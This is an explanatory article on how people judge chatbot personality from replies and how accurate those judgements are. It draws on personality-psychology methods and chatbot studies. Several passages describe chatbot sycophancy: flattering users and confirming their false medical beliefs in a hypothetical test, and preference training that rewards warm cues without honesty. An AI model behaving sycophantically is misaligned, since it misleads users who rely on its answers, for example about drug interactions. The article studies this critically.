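# How people infer personality traits from AI model outputs, and how accurate those inferences are

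## Personality traits, chatbots and what "accurate" means

People tend to describe chatbots, programs that hold conversations in ordinary language, as they would describe a person, using words like "warm", "snarky", "cautious" or "eager to please". Many then expect a chatbot to show the same traits in situations they have not seen. For example, a user might spend a few evenings talking with a chatbot about a hard move to a new city and come to think of it as warm because its replies are kind and patient. A week later, the user might ask whether a new blood-pressure tablet is safe to take with ibuprofen and believe the answer, assuming that such a friendly chatbot would be honest about a danger.

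The user inferred a trait from a handful of replies, then used that trait to make a prediction about a medical answer. Either inference can be wrong. Psychologists have studied both kinds of inference about people for most of a century, and their definitions and methods apply fairly well to chatbots, though not in every case.

A trait is a lasting tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations. Because this definition concerns behaviour, one can ask whether a chatbot is warm without settling whether it feels anything. A perceived trait is one that an observer attributes to a model after reading its output. The observer infers the trait from cues, which are observable features of a reply such as an apology, a joke or a hedge. Psychologists often describe this step with the lens model.

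The standard list of human traits is the Big Five: openness (curiosity about ideas and experiences), conscientiousness (care and follow-through), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (kindness and cooperation) and neuroticism (proneness to worry and low moods). Some researchers reverse the last one and call it emotional stability. *An Other Perspective on Personality* (Connelly and Ones, 2010) pooled 263 samples of people whom others had rated, and sorted the ratings by these five traits because the same five appear across questionnaires, languages and cultures.

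Warmth, the impression of friendliness and good intent, is closest to agreeableness. Honesty is not a separate trait among the five. The user with the tablets has therefore inferred honesty from warmth, on a hunch that the two go together. One reason to doubt this hunch, particularly with a chatbot, is that sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy) can look very much like warmth in a chat about moving house. The same behavior could be harmful in an answer about drug interactions.

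### What the user is judging

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text how to continue a passage. Developers then shape how the model behaves as an assistant through post-training. The character it presents, called its persona, may come from that training or from instructions. The user sees a product, in which a company has given the model a system prompt, a set of instructions it receives before the user's first message. When a user says "it's warm", "it" could refer to the model, the persona or the product.

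For *Can LLM "Self-report"?*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) built 500 chatbots from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each chatbot's prompt used five adjectives, all strengthened with "extremely", to push one Big Five trait up or down, and gave the chatbot one of five jobs, such as interviewing a job candidate or planning a trip. Five hundred people then talked with one chatbot each and rated its personality. Among the job interviewers, chatbots with agreeable prompts got an average agreeableness rating of 4.20 out of 5, while those with disagreeable prompts got 1.57, a difference of more than half the scale. But among chatbots that gave emotional support, conscientiousness ratings were about the same for those with conscientious prompts (3.93) and those with the opposite prompts (3.97).

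"GPT-4o is agreeable" is therefore an incomplete claim without the instructions the model was given. If the warmth in our example came from the system prompt, the company can quickly remove it without changing what the model learned about drug interactions. Another product that uses the same model may never have had that warmth.

### Three tests of a trait judgement

For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, many psychologists avoided asking whether personality judgements are accurate. David Funder, a psychologist who helped revive the question, explains why in the W. W. Norton textbook chapter *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment*. Nobody could say what would make a judgement right, since any check seemed only to compare one person's opinion with another's. Funder proposes treating a judgement like a psychological test and checking whether different kinds of evidence support it. Connelly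 and Ones use three kinds, which have become the usual ones.

*Consensus* is agreement among observers about the same target, whether or not they are right. *Self-other agreement* is the correlation between targets' self-ratings and observers' ratings of them. *Predictive accuracy* is how well a judgement predicts the target's behaviour in situations the observer has not seen.

A judgement can be accurate in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose that twenty people read the conversations about the move, and nineteen rate the chatbot as honest. The chatbot also rates itself as highly honest on a self-report inventory (a questionnaire on which it rates statements about itself). A researcher then gives it fifty medical questions, each from a user who holds a false belief and plainly hopes to hear it confirmed, and the chatbot confirms thirty of those beliefs. The nineteen readers agreed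 with one another and with the chatbot's self-rating, but they predicted its behaviour badly. The twentieth reader, who had found the chatbot a little too keen to please, predicted its behaviour best despite disagreeing with the other readers and the self-rating.

This happens with human targets too. In a 1998 study by Melinda Blackman and Funder, judges watched between 5 and 30 minutes of videotaped conversation and then described one of the people in it. According to W. W. Norton's chapter, agreement among the judges barely changed, from .24 after 5 minutes to .26 after 30, while their agreement with the targets' self-descriptions rose from .21 to .27. Funder's explanation is that judges agree from the start partly because their first impressions rely on shared stereotypes, and that their shared impressions become more accurate as they watch more.

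Consensus is still useful, mostly for detecting errors. *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* notes that two judges who disagree about a trait cannot both be right. Wide disagreement about a chatbot is a sign that someone's impression is wrong, but close agreement could come from a shared stereotype about friendly machines.

Predictive accuracy matters most for the user with the tablets, but it is the test researchers use least when they study people. In *A large-scale, gamified online assessment of first impressions*, Rau, Grosz and Back (2025) attribute this to the difficulty of following people around to see what they do. Most studies use self-ratings as the standard instead, which makes Rau and his co-authors uneasy because the questionnaire items are abstract and people shade their answers in a flattering direction. Behaviour is easier to test in chatbots, because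 a researcher can run the same chatbot through thousands of staged situations, but what a model's questionnaire answers measure is an open question.

### Correlation and reliability

Nearly all the evidence comes as correlations. A correlation is a number between −1 and +1 that expresses how closely two measures go together across a set of targets. If people who score higher on a sociability test also go to more parties, the correlation is positive; if the test score doesn't help predict party-going, it is near zero. Funder illustrates the size of a correlation by splitting people into a high half and a low half on each measure. If the correlation between the splits is .30, knowing someone's half on one measure lets you predict their half on the other correctly about 65% of the time. With a correlation of .40, you would be correct about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

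Kenny (2021), a psychologist who developed much of the statistics of person perception, points out that self-other agreement cannot be measured unless the targets differ. This can make accurate ratings of chatbots look inaccurate. If every assistant were about equally warm, raters could describe each one correctly and the correlation would still be near zero, because there would be almost no differences to detect.

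Reliability is the share of variation in a score that reflects real differences rather than measurement noise. Someone who rates a chatbot from one reply is responding partly to its general manner and partly to the particular topic, wording and moment. The more these particulars affect the rating, the lower its reliability. Much of the longest debate in personality psychology was about how large such effects are.

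### Is human behaviour consistent?

Walter Mischel's *Personality and Assessment* (1968) argued that behaviour varies too much from one situation to another for broad traits to be of much use. His central evidence was that correlations between a personality score and behaviour, or between behaviour in one situation and behaviour in another, seldom rose above .30, or at most .40. If correlations could go no higher, critics said, then the consistency people saw in one another's character was largely an illusion. Funder reviews the dispute in a companion chapter, *The Person-Situation Debate* (W. W. Norton).

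Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that the critics were looking at single acts. Any one act reflects the person's tendency plus whatever was going on at the time. Average over many occasions and the accidents tend to cancel, while the tendency remains. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the size of the effect. If *r* is the correlation between single occasions and *k* is the number of occasions in the average, then

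reliability of the average = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

If single occasions correlate only .20 with each other, the reliability of an average of 25 occasions is (25 × .20) / (1 + 24 × .20) = 5 / 5.8, or about .86. An average of four occasions would have a reliability of .50, and an average of ten would have .71.

Single acts remain hard to predict even with averaging. Under the same assumptions, a person's average over 25 occasions correlates only about .42 with what that person does on the next one, and further observation cannot raise the correlation above .45, the square root of .20. Mischel and Epstein were largely talking about different predictions. The same distinction applies to chatbots. The user with the tablets cares about one answer, while a hospital choosing a chatbot for its patients cares about the average over many thousands, so a well-measured trait could be much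 more useful to the hospital.

Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses*, tested the averaging argument on daily life. For six weeks, 42 students wore watches that went off at two random times a day, and each time they recorded how they felt and what they were doing. They made 3,512 reports in total. Students' average level of positive feeling at work correlated .77 with their average level at leisure, after a correction for measurement error. Diener and Larsen then used the Spearman-Brown formula in reverse to estimate the correlation between a single random moment at work and a single random moment at leisure, and got .11.

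Averaging did not always produce consistency, however. How sociable the students felt at work had almost no relation to how sociable they felt at leisure (.01), even on averages of about 28 occasions each. Life satisfaction, by contrast, correlated .67 between single moments. Diener and Larsen concluded that psychologists should stop debating whether consistency exists and find out what controls it. That seems the right approach to a chatbot too, since some of its tendencies may carry over from one situation to another and others may not.

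They also distinguished stability over time from consistency across situations, which people often confuse. By 1979 Mischel accepted that behaviour was fairly stable over time but still saw little consistency across situations. He later suggested that people believe in traits because they notice the stability. The user in the example could likewise mistake stability for consistency. Several friendly evenings are evidence that the chatbot will be friendly on another such evening, but weaker evidence of how it will behave in other situations. The Spearman-Brown formula doesn't solve this problem. An average represents only the kinds of occasion that went into it, so 25 chats about moving house give a reliable measure of how the chatbot talks about moving house, but not of how it talks in general.

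Recent studies in which people report their behaviour several times a day find more consistency than Mischel's figures suggest. In *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (2026), differences between people accounted for 48 to 58 percent of the variation in momentary Big Five behaviour, and changes within each person from moment to moment accounted for the rest. A between-person share of 50 percent is equivalent to a correlation of .50 between single occasions, so six occasions would give about as reliable a measure as the 25 above. But because people rated themselves, a habit of choosing high or low numbers would inflate the between-person share.

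Funder adds two arguments that do not depend on averaging. The first is that a correlation of .40 is not small. When he and Daniel Ozer went back to famous experiments on the power of situations, including Stanley Milgram's on obedience, they found effects equivalent to correlations of about .36 to .42, about the same as the supposed ceiling for traits. The second is that a trait claim describes how someone compares with others. Nearly everyone talks more at a party than in a queue at a government office, but the most talkative person at the party is probably also the most talkative in the queue. Similarly, a chatbot could become much more formal when the subject is medicine and still be warmer than its rivals, so a user who judges its traits correctly may still be quite wrong about the tone or content of its next reply.

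### How well people do with one another

It would be unfair to hold judgements of chatbots to a standard that judgements of people do not meet. The usual benchmark for agreement between people's ratings of themselves and other people's ratings of them comes from Connolly, Kavanagh and Viswesvaran (2007). *The convergent validity between self and observer ratings of personality* pooled earlier studies and found a modest mean correlation of .36 across the Big Five, a figure Zou and colleagues also cite in their chatbot study. In Funder's illustration of such correlations, an observer's rating would place about 68 people in 100 in the same half of a trait, high or low, as their own rating does.

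The benchmark depends on the method. Kenny puts self-other agreement at only about .20 when each self-rating is compared with a single observer's rating. Kenny also notes that Connelly and Ones found .46 for pairs who knew each other well and .38 for strangers and casual acquaintances. Correcting for measurement error raises a correlation, as does averaging over several observers, for the reason Epstein gave. A figure for chatbots can be compared with the .36 only if we know how many raters produced each score and how long they had spent with the person or chatbot they were rating.

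## How readers get from a reply to a trait

Unlike the .36 benchmark, the lens model helps explain how people infer a trait from a few remarks, and why someone who judges friends fairly well might misjudge a chatbot. It does this by separating how well a cue indicates a trait from how much an observer relies on that cue.

### The lens model

Egon Brunswik, a psychologist who studied perception, developed the lens model to explain how people judge things they cannot observe directly, such as how far away an object is. They rely on cues like the object's apparent size and clarity, and every cue is sometimes misleading. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, trace the idea to Brunswik's colleague Fritz Heider and describe its later use for other kinds of judgement. In 1955, for example, Kenneth Hammond compared ten clinical psychologists' estimates of the IQs of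 78 patients with the patients' scores on a standard test. The psychologists based their estimates on only four features of each patient's responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. The median correlation between their estimates and the IQ scores was .47.

In the model, each cue has a *validity*, which is how strongly it is related to the trait, and a *utilization*, which is how strongly it is related to the observer's judgement. For example, when a reader judges how honest various chatbots are from their replies, a friendly tone might strongly influence the reader despite having almost no validity. Corrections of the user's mistakes might be much more valid, but the reader might barely notice them. Cues also overlap. A chatbot that uses many exclamation marks probably uses many emojis too, so the second cue adds less information than it seems to.

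To combine all this into one figure for accuracy, a researcher fits two formulas to the same cues. One predicts the trait from a weighted sum of the cues, and the other predicts the observer's judgement. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the resulting lens model equation:

*r* = *G* × *Re* × *Rs* + *C* × √(1 − *Re*²) × √(1 − *Rs*²)

- *r* is accuracy, the correlation between the judgements and the trait.
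- *Re* is the correlation between the trait and the best weighted sum of the cues. The *e* stands for the environment, and a low *Re* means that the cues contain little information about the trait, whoever reads them.
- *Rs* is the correlation between the observer's judgements and the weighted sum that best predicts them. Someone who rates the same reply differently on Monday and Thursday has a lower *Rs*.
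- *G* is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is high when the observer gives the cues about the right relative weights.
- *C* is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It rises above zero if the observer picks up something valid that the researcher did not measure, or correctly uses a cue in a way that a weighted sum cannot express.

For a reader with *G* = .9, *Rs* = .8 and *C* = 0, accuracy is .9 × .5 × .8 = .36 when *Re* is .5, the same as the benchmark for people judging people. If *Re* is .1, accuracy falls to .07. In Funder's illustration of correlations, this means the reader places about 54 targets in 100 in the correct half instead of 68. The reader uses the same weights and takes the same care in both cases, and has no obvious reason to feel less confident in the second.

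Greater consistency would not help this reader much. Perfect consistency (*Rs* = 1) would raise accuracy from .36 to .45 in the first case, but only from .07 to .09 in the second. Responding to a valid cue that the researcher had not measured could help more. If the reader also did that, and *C* were .3, accuracy in the second case would be about .25.

Karelaia and Hogarth collected results from 259 judgement tasks, from weather forecasts to assessments of other people. Average accuracy was .55, with *G* at .81, *Rs* at .80 and *Re* at .79. *G* and *Rs* were almost unrelated to *Re* (correlations of −.01 and .08), so people seem to apply their rules about as consistently when the cues are poor as when they are good. Observers weighted the cues less well when there were more than three (an average *G* of .71, against .88 for two or three), and a chatbot's reply contains far more than three.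 Judging character may be harder than the average task. *A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement as Defined by the Lens Model Equation* pooled 43 tasks and reported accuracy of .42 overall and .22 in studies from psychology.

### From the trait to the cue

The equation gives the size of the failure, and David Funder's Realistic Accuracy Model helps show where it occurs. The model, described in *Accurate Personality Judgment*, has four stages. The target must do something *relevant* to the trait, the behaviour must be *available* to the judge, and the judge must *detect* it and then *utilize* it correctly. Accuracy is hard to achieve because a judgement must pass all four, a point also made in W. W. Norton's *Wrapping It Up*. If each stage succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four would succeed only 41% of the time.

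Relevance changes most when the target is a model. A person who listens patiently to someone else's worries for three evenings is probably a patient person, because patience takes effort and an impatient person would have found an excuse to leave. A chatbot gives up nothing by staying in the conversation. Its patience comes from its training and instructions, and doesn't establish whether these also produced a concern for the user's interests.

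Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, tested language models with about 8,000 multiple-choice questions. They found distinct and consistent patterns of answers that depended heavily on the training data, including the post-training data. They had trouble prompting models to show some traits, such as low conscientiousness or high psychopathy. So a chatbot's manner need not be superficial. But a stable pattern can still mislead readers who assume that it has the same causes as in a person and therefore comes with the same other traits.

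One common kind of post-training gives a specific reason to doubt inferences from replies to traits. People compare replies and choose the ones they prefer, and the developer then trains the model to produce more replies like those. The raters see only the text, so if a sympathetic opening makes them prefer a reply, the training makes such openings more common, whether or not it also makes the model more careful about the user's interests. Over many rounds, it can produce all the pleasant cues that accompany a kind disposition in people without producing the disposition.

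In the lens model, training on raters' preferences lowers *Re* in two ways. The cue comes to depend on what raters like, so it indicates less about anything else. And if every developer trains for the same preferences, assistants will differ less in the cue, so readers will have little to tell them apart by. The reduction should be smaller for qualities that raters can check. A rater who knows the capital of Australia will mark down a wrong answer however charming it is, and so rewards accuracy itself. The reduction should be greatest for traits such as being honest when the user cannot check the answer, because a single reply shows a rater almost nothing about them. How large these effects are is an open question. To measure them, researchers would have to compare the validity of the same cues before and after this kind of training.

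Some indirect evidence suggests that pleasant cues have become standard. In *The Artificial Personality Model*, Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026) showed people one of several versions of a customer-service chat. Ordinary GPT-4o, with no instructions about personality, scored 4.28 out of 5 for helpfulness, and a version written to seem as service-minded as possible scored 4.23. Users do sometimes notice excessive pleasantness. Dregger and colleagues note that OpenAI withdrew a GPT update in 2025 after users complained of its "toxic positivity".

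Availability, the next stage, depends on the situation. Friendly conversations about moving house offer many chances to show warmth but hardly any to show honesty under pressure, because nothing in them makes the truth unwelcome. Gjurković (2025), in *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media*, built a program around Funder's four stages to judge people from their Reddit comments. It matches these with items from personality questionnaires and, unlike most people judging chatbots, gives no score for a trait when it finds too few matches. The same person's comments might therefore support an estimate of openness but not of neuroticism.

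Users usually can't see the system prompt, which would explain much of what they see a chatbot do. But they can test a chatbot repeatedly in ways that would strain a friendship. For example, a user who wants to know whether a chatbot will contradict a false belief can state one, read the reply, and try again in a new conversation.

### Cues that readers miss or misread

The last two stages take place in the reader, and people can fail at them even when a conversation contains ample evidence. Yan, Jin and colleagues found this in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (May 2026). They put 786 people into text chats in groups of three, some of which included AI agents presented as ordinary teammates. The groups ranked items for survival, discussed an ethical dilemma or wrote something creative. Each participant then judged whether each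 teammate was a human or an AI.

Participants identified 32% of the AI agents as AI, but they also took 28% of the humans for AI, so they did not reliably beat guessing. A statistical model using features of the same conversations identified the AI in 95% of the groups with two humans and one agent, where guessing would succeed in 33%. The agents used a wider vocabulary, fewer function words (small grammatical words such as "the" and "of"), a more positive tone and a more conversational style than the humans did. Participants made little use of these differences and misread one, since they were less likely to suspect a teammate who wrote conversationally.

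The themes in participants' explanations were also at most weakly related to whether their judgements were correct. The explanations averaged 12 words, and about 60% expressed a general sense that the teammate seemed human or fluent. Others mentioned fast replies or a scripted feel. A user who says a chatbot "just seems genuine" may likewise be describing their impression accurately without giving any evidence that it is correct.

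Here *Re* was high but accuracy was close to zero, the reverse of the earlier example in which a competent reader had poor cues. Guessing whether a teammate is an AI differs from rating its traits, which people may have practised more. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to assume that readers will use a cue just because it is there. Telling them which cues matter might help. In studies of learning, Karelaia and Hogarth found that information about how the cues relate to the answer improved judgement more than other kinds of feedback.

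Readers can also notice a cue but infer the wrong trait from it. In *User Perceptions of Extraversion in Chatbots after Repeated Use*, Völkel, Schoedel and colleagues (2022) wrote three stress-tracking chatbots, using findings about how extraverted and introverted people write. The extraverted one sent long, informal messages full of emojis, exclamation marks and stretched words such as "perfecttt". The introverted one was brief and formal, avoided contractions and used "transpire" instead of "happen". The third had neither set of cues. Thirty-four people used each chatbot for four days and then rated it on the extraversion items of a standard personality questionnaire designed for people.

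| Chatbot | Average extraversion rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Written as extraverted | 4.01 |
| Written as average | 3.41 |
| Written as introverted | 3.32 |

The extraverted chatbot clearly differed from the other two, which did not reliably differ from each other. Even the introverted one scored slightly above the human average of 3.23. Participants noticed its formality and brevity, but in their own words they called it "professional" and "straight to the point", which Völkel and colleagues classed as conscientiousness. Terse, formal writing may suggest that a person wants to end the conversation, but in software it suggests efficiency. All three chatbots also messaged their users every day, which, as the researchers point out, is not how an introvert behaves.

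The reader's beliefs about the author can affect the judgement too. In *PersonaLLM*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 personas that combined a high or low level of each Big Five trait, for example "introverted, antagonistic, conscientious, emotionally stable, and open to experience". Each persona wrote an 800-word personal story without naming its traits. Readers of the GPT-4 stories then rated the writer's personality. For some traits, they identified the assigned level with up to 80% accuracy, where Jiang and colleagues put chance at 50%. These figures are for groups of five readers, so they probably overstate how accurate an individual reader would be.

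Accuracy dropped significantly when readers knew that an AI had written the stories. The cues were equally valid in both conditions, so the lens model's *Re* could not have changed, and the loss must have come from how readers interpreted the cues. Readers who knew found the stories as readable, coherent and believable as those who didn't, but less personal. Perhaps they stopped treating an anecdote about a crowded party as evidence about its author. That would generally be sensible, but here it would have made them less accurate, because the personas had shaped the stories. Chatbot users normally know that they are talking to an AI, so the lower accuracy of the informed readers is more relevant to them.

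### Halo effects and hidden instructions

The halo effect is the tendency for one favourable impression to raise judgements of unrelated qualities. Völkel and colleagues wrote their cues to convey extraversion, but participants mentioned agreeableness more often than any other quality when describing the extraverted chatbot. Of the 21 people who liked it best, 14 gave its friendliness as a reason, and one felt that it "seemed like she genuinely cared more", although every chatbot in the study followed a fixed script.

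Some of these inferences are reasonable rather than a halo effect. Extraversion and agreeableness are somewhat correlated in people, so a person's level of one is a clue to the other. People with a favourable impression of someone can even judge that person more accurately. According to *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?*, attractive people tend to be more socially confident, and confident people may reveal more of what they are like. A chatbot's polish has no such connection with how much it reveals about itself, because a developer can add polish to any persona, including one designed to conceal something.

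A halo can be hard to spot because a flattering description is often partly true. *Intrapersonal Behavioral Coordination and Expressive Accuracy During First Impressions* distinguishes knowing how someone resembles the average person from knowing how they differ. The average person's profile is fairly flattering, so a judge can do well on the first just by being positive about everyone. Similarly, someone who describes every chatbot as more helpful than hostile will usually be right, but won't have learned which one to trust with a medical question.

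People also tend to attribute behaviour to character and neglect the situation, which psychologists call the fundamental attribution error. With a chatbot, they often overlook an instruction it was given. Yan and colleagues told some of their AI agents to be supportive and others to be contrarian. Participants' average trust rating was 5.57 for the supportive agents, 4.87 for the contrarian ones and 5.47 for human teammates. The instruction determined how the agent behaved towards its teammates, and a contrarian teammate can be more useful when the group is about to make a mistake.

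Funder (1987), in *Errors and Mistakes*, argues that a laboratory "error", a judgement that departs from some model of how people should reason, is not necessarily a mistake about the world. Suppose a company's system prompt makes its chatbot warm, and a user attributes the warmth to the chatbot's character. The user is wrong about the cause, but will still correctly predict more warm conversations as long as the prompt doesn't change. The error becomes a mistake when the user relies on it to predict behaviour the prompt doesn't cover, such as honesty.

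### A catalogue of cues

If readers misjudge cues, it helps to have a list of what the cues are. Dregger and colleagues published the latest version of their Artificial Personality Model in October 2026. Their scheme, which draws on earlier work, divides the cues a conversational agent can give into verbal, visual, auditory and invisible ones. Auditory cues, such as pitch, do not arise in a text chat. The others include:

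| Kind of cue | Examples in a text chat |
|---|---|
| Verbal, content | apologies, jokes, praise, small talk, agreement with the user's opinions |
| Verbal, style | formality, sentence complexity, variety of vocabulary |
| Visual | emoticons, typeface, typing errors, a picture of the agent |
| Invisible | response time, who starts the conversation |

The researchers then link particular cues to the impressions a designer might want. To seem professional, for example, a chatbot should apologise for a problem and blame itself or the company. Blaming the user or apologising too much makes it seem unprofessional. A weighted sum of cues cannot represent the way apologies help up to a point and then hurt, so a reader who understands this pattern would gain accuracy through *C* in the lens model equation.

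Dregger and colleagues tested their model in three experiments with 395 people. In the first, GPT-4o recommended films in one of four humour styles or with no style instructions. Raters easily recognised aggressive humour, which scored 4.00 out of 5 in the version designed to show it and 1.88 in the uninstructed one. They had more trouble with gentler kinds. The chatbot designed to be good-natured scored 3.04 for good-natured humour, while the one that joked at its own expense scored 3.47, though the difference was not reliable.

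In the second experiment, people watched a video of a customer returning a package. They rated the deliberately unhelpful version lower on every measure but mostly could not tell the medium-service version from the high-service one. In the third, a chatbot helped people identify fraudulent emails. Telling the chatbot to be artificial raised its machine-likeness rating from 2.88 to 4.06 but did not reliably change its monotony rating.

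Together with Völkel's results, this suggests that readers notice when an assistant departs from the usual manner of assistants, as with an insult or a stretched "perfecttt", but miss changes within that manner, such as slightly more formality or helpfulness. If so, readers will be least sensitive to differences among the mainstream chatbots they use.

Attempts to validate the questionnaire had mixed results. The researchers used factor analysis, which finds sets of items that people tend to answer alike, to test whether the items grouped into the traits in their model. The first and third experiments produced similar but not identical sets, and the second, with only 88 people, produced no stable ones. Extraversion never appeared as a separate trait. In the third experiment, the new scales had reliabilities between .74 and .93, compared with .25 to .53 for a short human Big Five questionnaire.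 These results leave some doubt about what Völkel's participants were rating on a human extraversion scale, although the large difference they saw between the chatbots must have come from something in the messages.

All three experiments measured people's impressions of a chatbot. One item in the questionnaire is "The system lies to the user", and someone who has discussed films with a chatbot for 15 minutes may have a firm impression of whether it lies but no way to check.

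### Recognising a persona and predicting behaviour

Every lens model study needs a proxy for the trait. In research on people it is often a self-rating, as in *How to know who you are through your short video selfies?*. In *PersonaLLM* it was an adjective in the prompt, so the readers who reached 80% accuracy were identifying the personality the researchers had told the model to adopt.

The model had learned from human writing how people expect an extravert to sound, and the readers had much the same expectations, so they could identify the adjective from the story. This shows that the model can portray a trait recognisably. It doesn't show whether the model would behave that way outside the story, just as an actor's convincing performance as a coward doesn't show whether the actor would run from a fire.

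Predicting what a chatbot will do in a situation the reader has not seen also depends on how strongly the assigned persona is linked to that behaviour. Even a moderately weak link can lose most of the accuracy. In Funder's illustration, 80% correct corresponds to a correlation of .60 between the reader's judgement and the persona. Suppose that the persona correlates .30 with the behaviour, and that the judgement is related to the behaviour only through the persona. The judgement then correlates .60 × .30 = .18 with the behaviour, so the reader would place about 59 chatbots in 100 in the correct half.

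The second link probably varies a great deal between behaviours. An instruction to be agreeable might control a chatbot's greetings almost completely but have little effect on its arithmetic. It could also make the chatbot much less likely to correct a user who is wrong about a drug interaction, when a trusting reader would expect the opposite. In that case, a reader who recognised the persona perfectly but took agreeableness as a sign of honesty would predict this less accurately than one who guessed.

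## Which traits people attribute to chatbots, and how far raters agree

In *PersonaLLM*, the researchers asked readers to rate the Big Five traits. When people choose their own words, they also call an assistant "helpful", "robotic" or "annoying", which do not obviously fit any of the five. To find out which traits people attribute to chatbots unprompted, researchers have used the same procedure that produced the Big Five.

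### The psycholexical method

The psycholexical method assumes that speakers eventually have a word for any difference between people that matters in everyday life, so a language's adjectives are a rough list of the traits its speakers notice. Researchers collect the words, ask many people to rate how well each one describes some target, and then use factor analysis to find which words' ratings vary together. For human personality, collecting the words alone took decades. Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert took 17,953 terms from a dictionary in 1936, and by 1990 Lewis Goldberg had a list of 339 adjectives.

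Factor analysis is easiest to follow with three words. Suppose several hundred people rate chatbots as warm, kind and friendly, and the ratings correlate .56 for warm and kind, .48 for warm and friendly, and .42 for kind and friendly. Could a single unobserved quality, a *factor*, account for all three correlations? If so, each word has a *loading*, which is its correlation with the factor, and the correlation between any two words is the product of their loadings. That is enough to solve for "warm":

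(loading of warm)² = (.56 × .48) / .42 = .64

"Warm" has a loading of .80, "kind" has .56 / .80 = .70, and "friendly" has .48 / .80 = .60. Squaring a loading gives the share of a word's variation that the factor accounts for, which is 64%, 49% and 36% for these words, or about 50% on average. The remaining variation is specific to each word or is noise.

If the list also includes "accurate", "thorough" and "useful", and these correlate with one another but hardly at all with the first three words, one factor cannot reproduce the pattern and the analysis needs a second. With hundreds of words, a computer finds the factors that best approximate the correlations, but a researcher has to name them. The researcher picks a label for each factor by reading the words with the highest loadings, and one researcher's "warmth" might be another's "good customer service".

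### Voice assistants in 2020

Völkel, Schoedel and colleagues (2020), in *Developing a Personality Model for Speech-based Conversational Agents Using the Psycholexical Approach*, applied the method to voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa. They collected descriptive words from three sources: a survey in which 135 people each gave five adjectives for an assistant, a laboratory study in which 30 people described three assistants after trying seven tasks on each, and 30,000 app reviews. "Helpful" and "friendly" were the most common words in both the survey and the laboratory study. Only 28 words appeared in all three sources and 493 appeared in just one, so collecting more data would probably have produced new words.

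The team added Goldberg's adjectives for human personality, which brought the total to 870 words, then cut the list to 349 by removing slang, ambiguous words and synonyms. Next, 744 people in the United States rated Siri, Alexa or Google Assistant, usually the one they used most, on every word. Ten factors accounted for 49% of the variation, which Völkel and colleagues consider comparable to results for human personality questionnaires. Eighty-six words did not clearly belong to any single factor.

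| Dimension | Some of its strongest words |
|---|---|
| Confrontational | abusive, deceitful, condescending |
| Dysfunctional | lazy, moody, forgetful |
| Serviceable | informative, accurate, dependable |
| Unstable | nervous, rude, temperamental |
| Approachable | gentle, calm, sincere |
| Social-Entertaining | humorous, playful, warm |
| Social-Inclined | agreeable, kind, patient |
| Social-Assisting | diplomatic, discreet, meticulous |
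| Self-Conscious | assertive, creative, proud |
| Artificial | robotic, fake, monotonous |

These dimensions differ from the Big Five. Agreeableness is spread over Approachable, Social-Inclined and Social-Assisting, and Artificial has no human counterpart. Several dimensions also combine personality with technical performance. For example, "moody" and "forgetful" share a factor with "inoperable".

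Approachable is the relevant dimension for the user with the tablets. It includes "gentle" and "relaxed" (both with loadings of .61), as well as "sincere" (.46) and "ethical" (.44). People who found an assistant gentle also tended to call it sincere, which is much the same inference the user made. "Accurate" belongs to another dimension, Serviceable, which correlates only .36 with Approachable.

Each person rated one assistant, and there were only three assistants, so the assistants' average ratings can differ in at most two independent ways, just as three points always lie on a plane. Most of the ten dimensions must therefore come from differences among the raters, including their experiences with the assistant, how strictly they judged it and what they took the words to mean. The study is good evidence about which traits people associate with each other, but much weaker evidence that those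 traits occur together in assistants, for example that gentle assistants are more sincere.

### A GPT-3 chatbot and eight sliders

Nikola Kovačević and colleagues (2024), in *The Personality Dimensions GPT-3 Expresses During Human-Chatbot Interactions*, applied the method to a chatbot built on a large language model, OpenAI's GPT-3. In the study, 86 people used the chatbot for three weeks and supplied 147 descriptors, which another 425 people then rated. Factor analysis produced eight dimensions: Decency, Profoundness, Instability, Vibrancy, Engagement, Neuroticism, Serviceability and Subservience.

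Some of these traits resemble parts of the Big Five. Decency is close to agreeableness, much of extraversion is split between Vibrancy and Engagement, and much of human neuroticism is split between Instability and Neuroticism. Dregger and colleagues also name Profoundness as an example of overlap and pair it with conscientiousness, though it sounds like openness. Serviceability and Subservience have no real equivalent, because they concern how the chatbot treats the person it works for. Serviceability's words surprisingly include "assertive" and "overbearing" alongside "efficient" and "precise".

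Both sets of dimensions are based on outdated systems. The voice assistants of 2020 could barely hold a conversation, and Völkel and colleagues expected people's perceptions to change as the technology improved. GPT-3 is several generations old. In a second 2024 study, Kovačević's group used only five dimensions instead of eight: vibrancy, conscientiousness, civility, artificiality and neuroticism.

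Later work has nonetheless used the eight traits. Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Flexible*, turned them into sliders from 1 to 5 and let 60 people adjust a chatbot built on GPT-4.1. Each participant had one conversation about stress before a deadline, one about a nightmare involving a giant talking sandwich, and one about leading a difficult team. They set all eight sliders at the start and could then move one after each of six exchanges. The system prompt described every level of every slider and included an instruction to make the differences obvious.

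The traits people wanted depended on the task. For the nightmare task, 58% ended with a chatbot high in Serviceability, Profoundness, Engagement and Decency. For the team problem task, 58% ended with one high in only Serviceability and Decency. For the deadline task, 47% chose high settings on five dimensions and 38% on Serviceability alone. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues conclude that Engagement, Decency and Serviceability are baseline expectations and that the other dimensions should be adjustable.

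Participants also marked which traits they had found noticeable or relevant. Engagement was the most common choice in all three tasks, marked by 39 to 43 of the 60 participants, while no more than 8 marked Neuroticism in any task. Someone who had turned Neuroticism down to 1 would have had little to notice, so the low count doesn't show that the trait is unimportant. The same person might have noticed it a great deal at 5.

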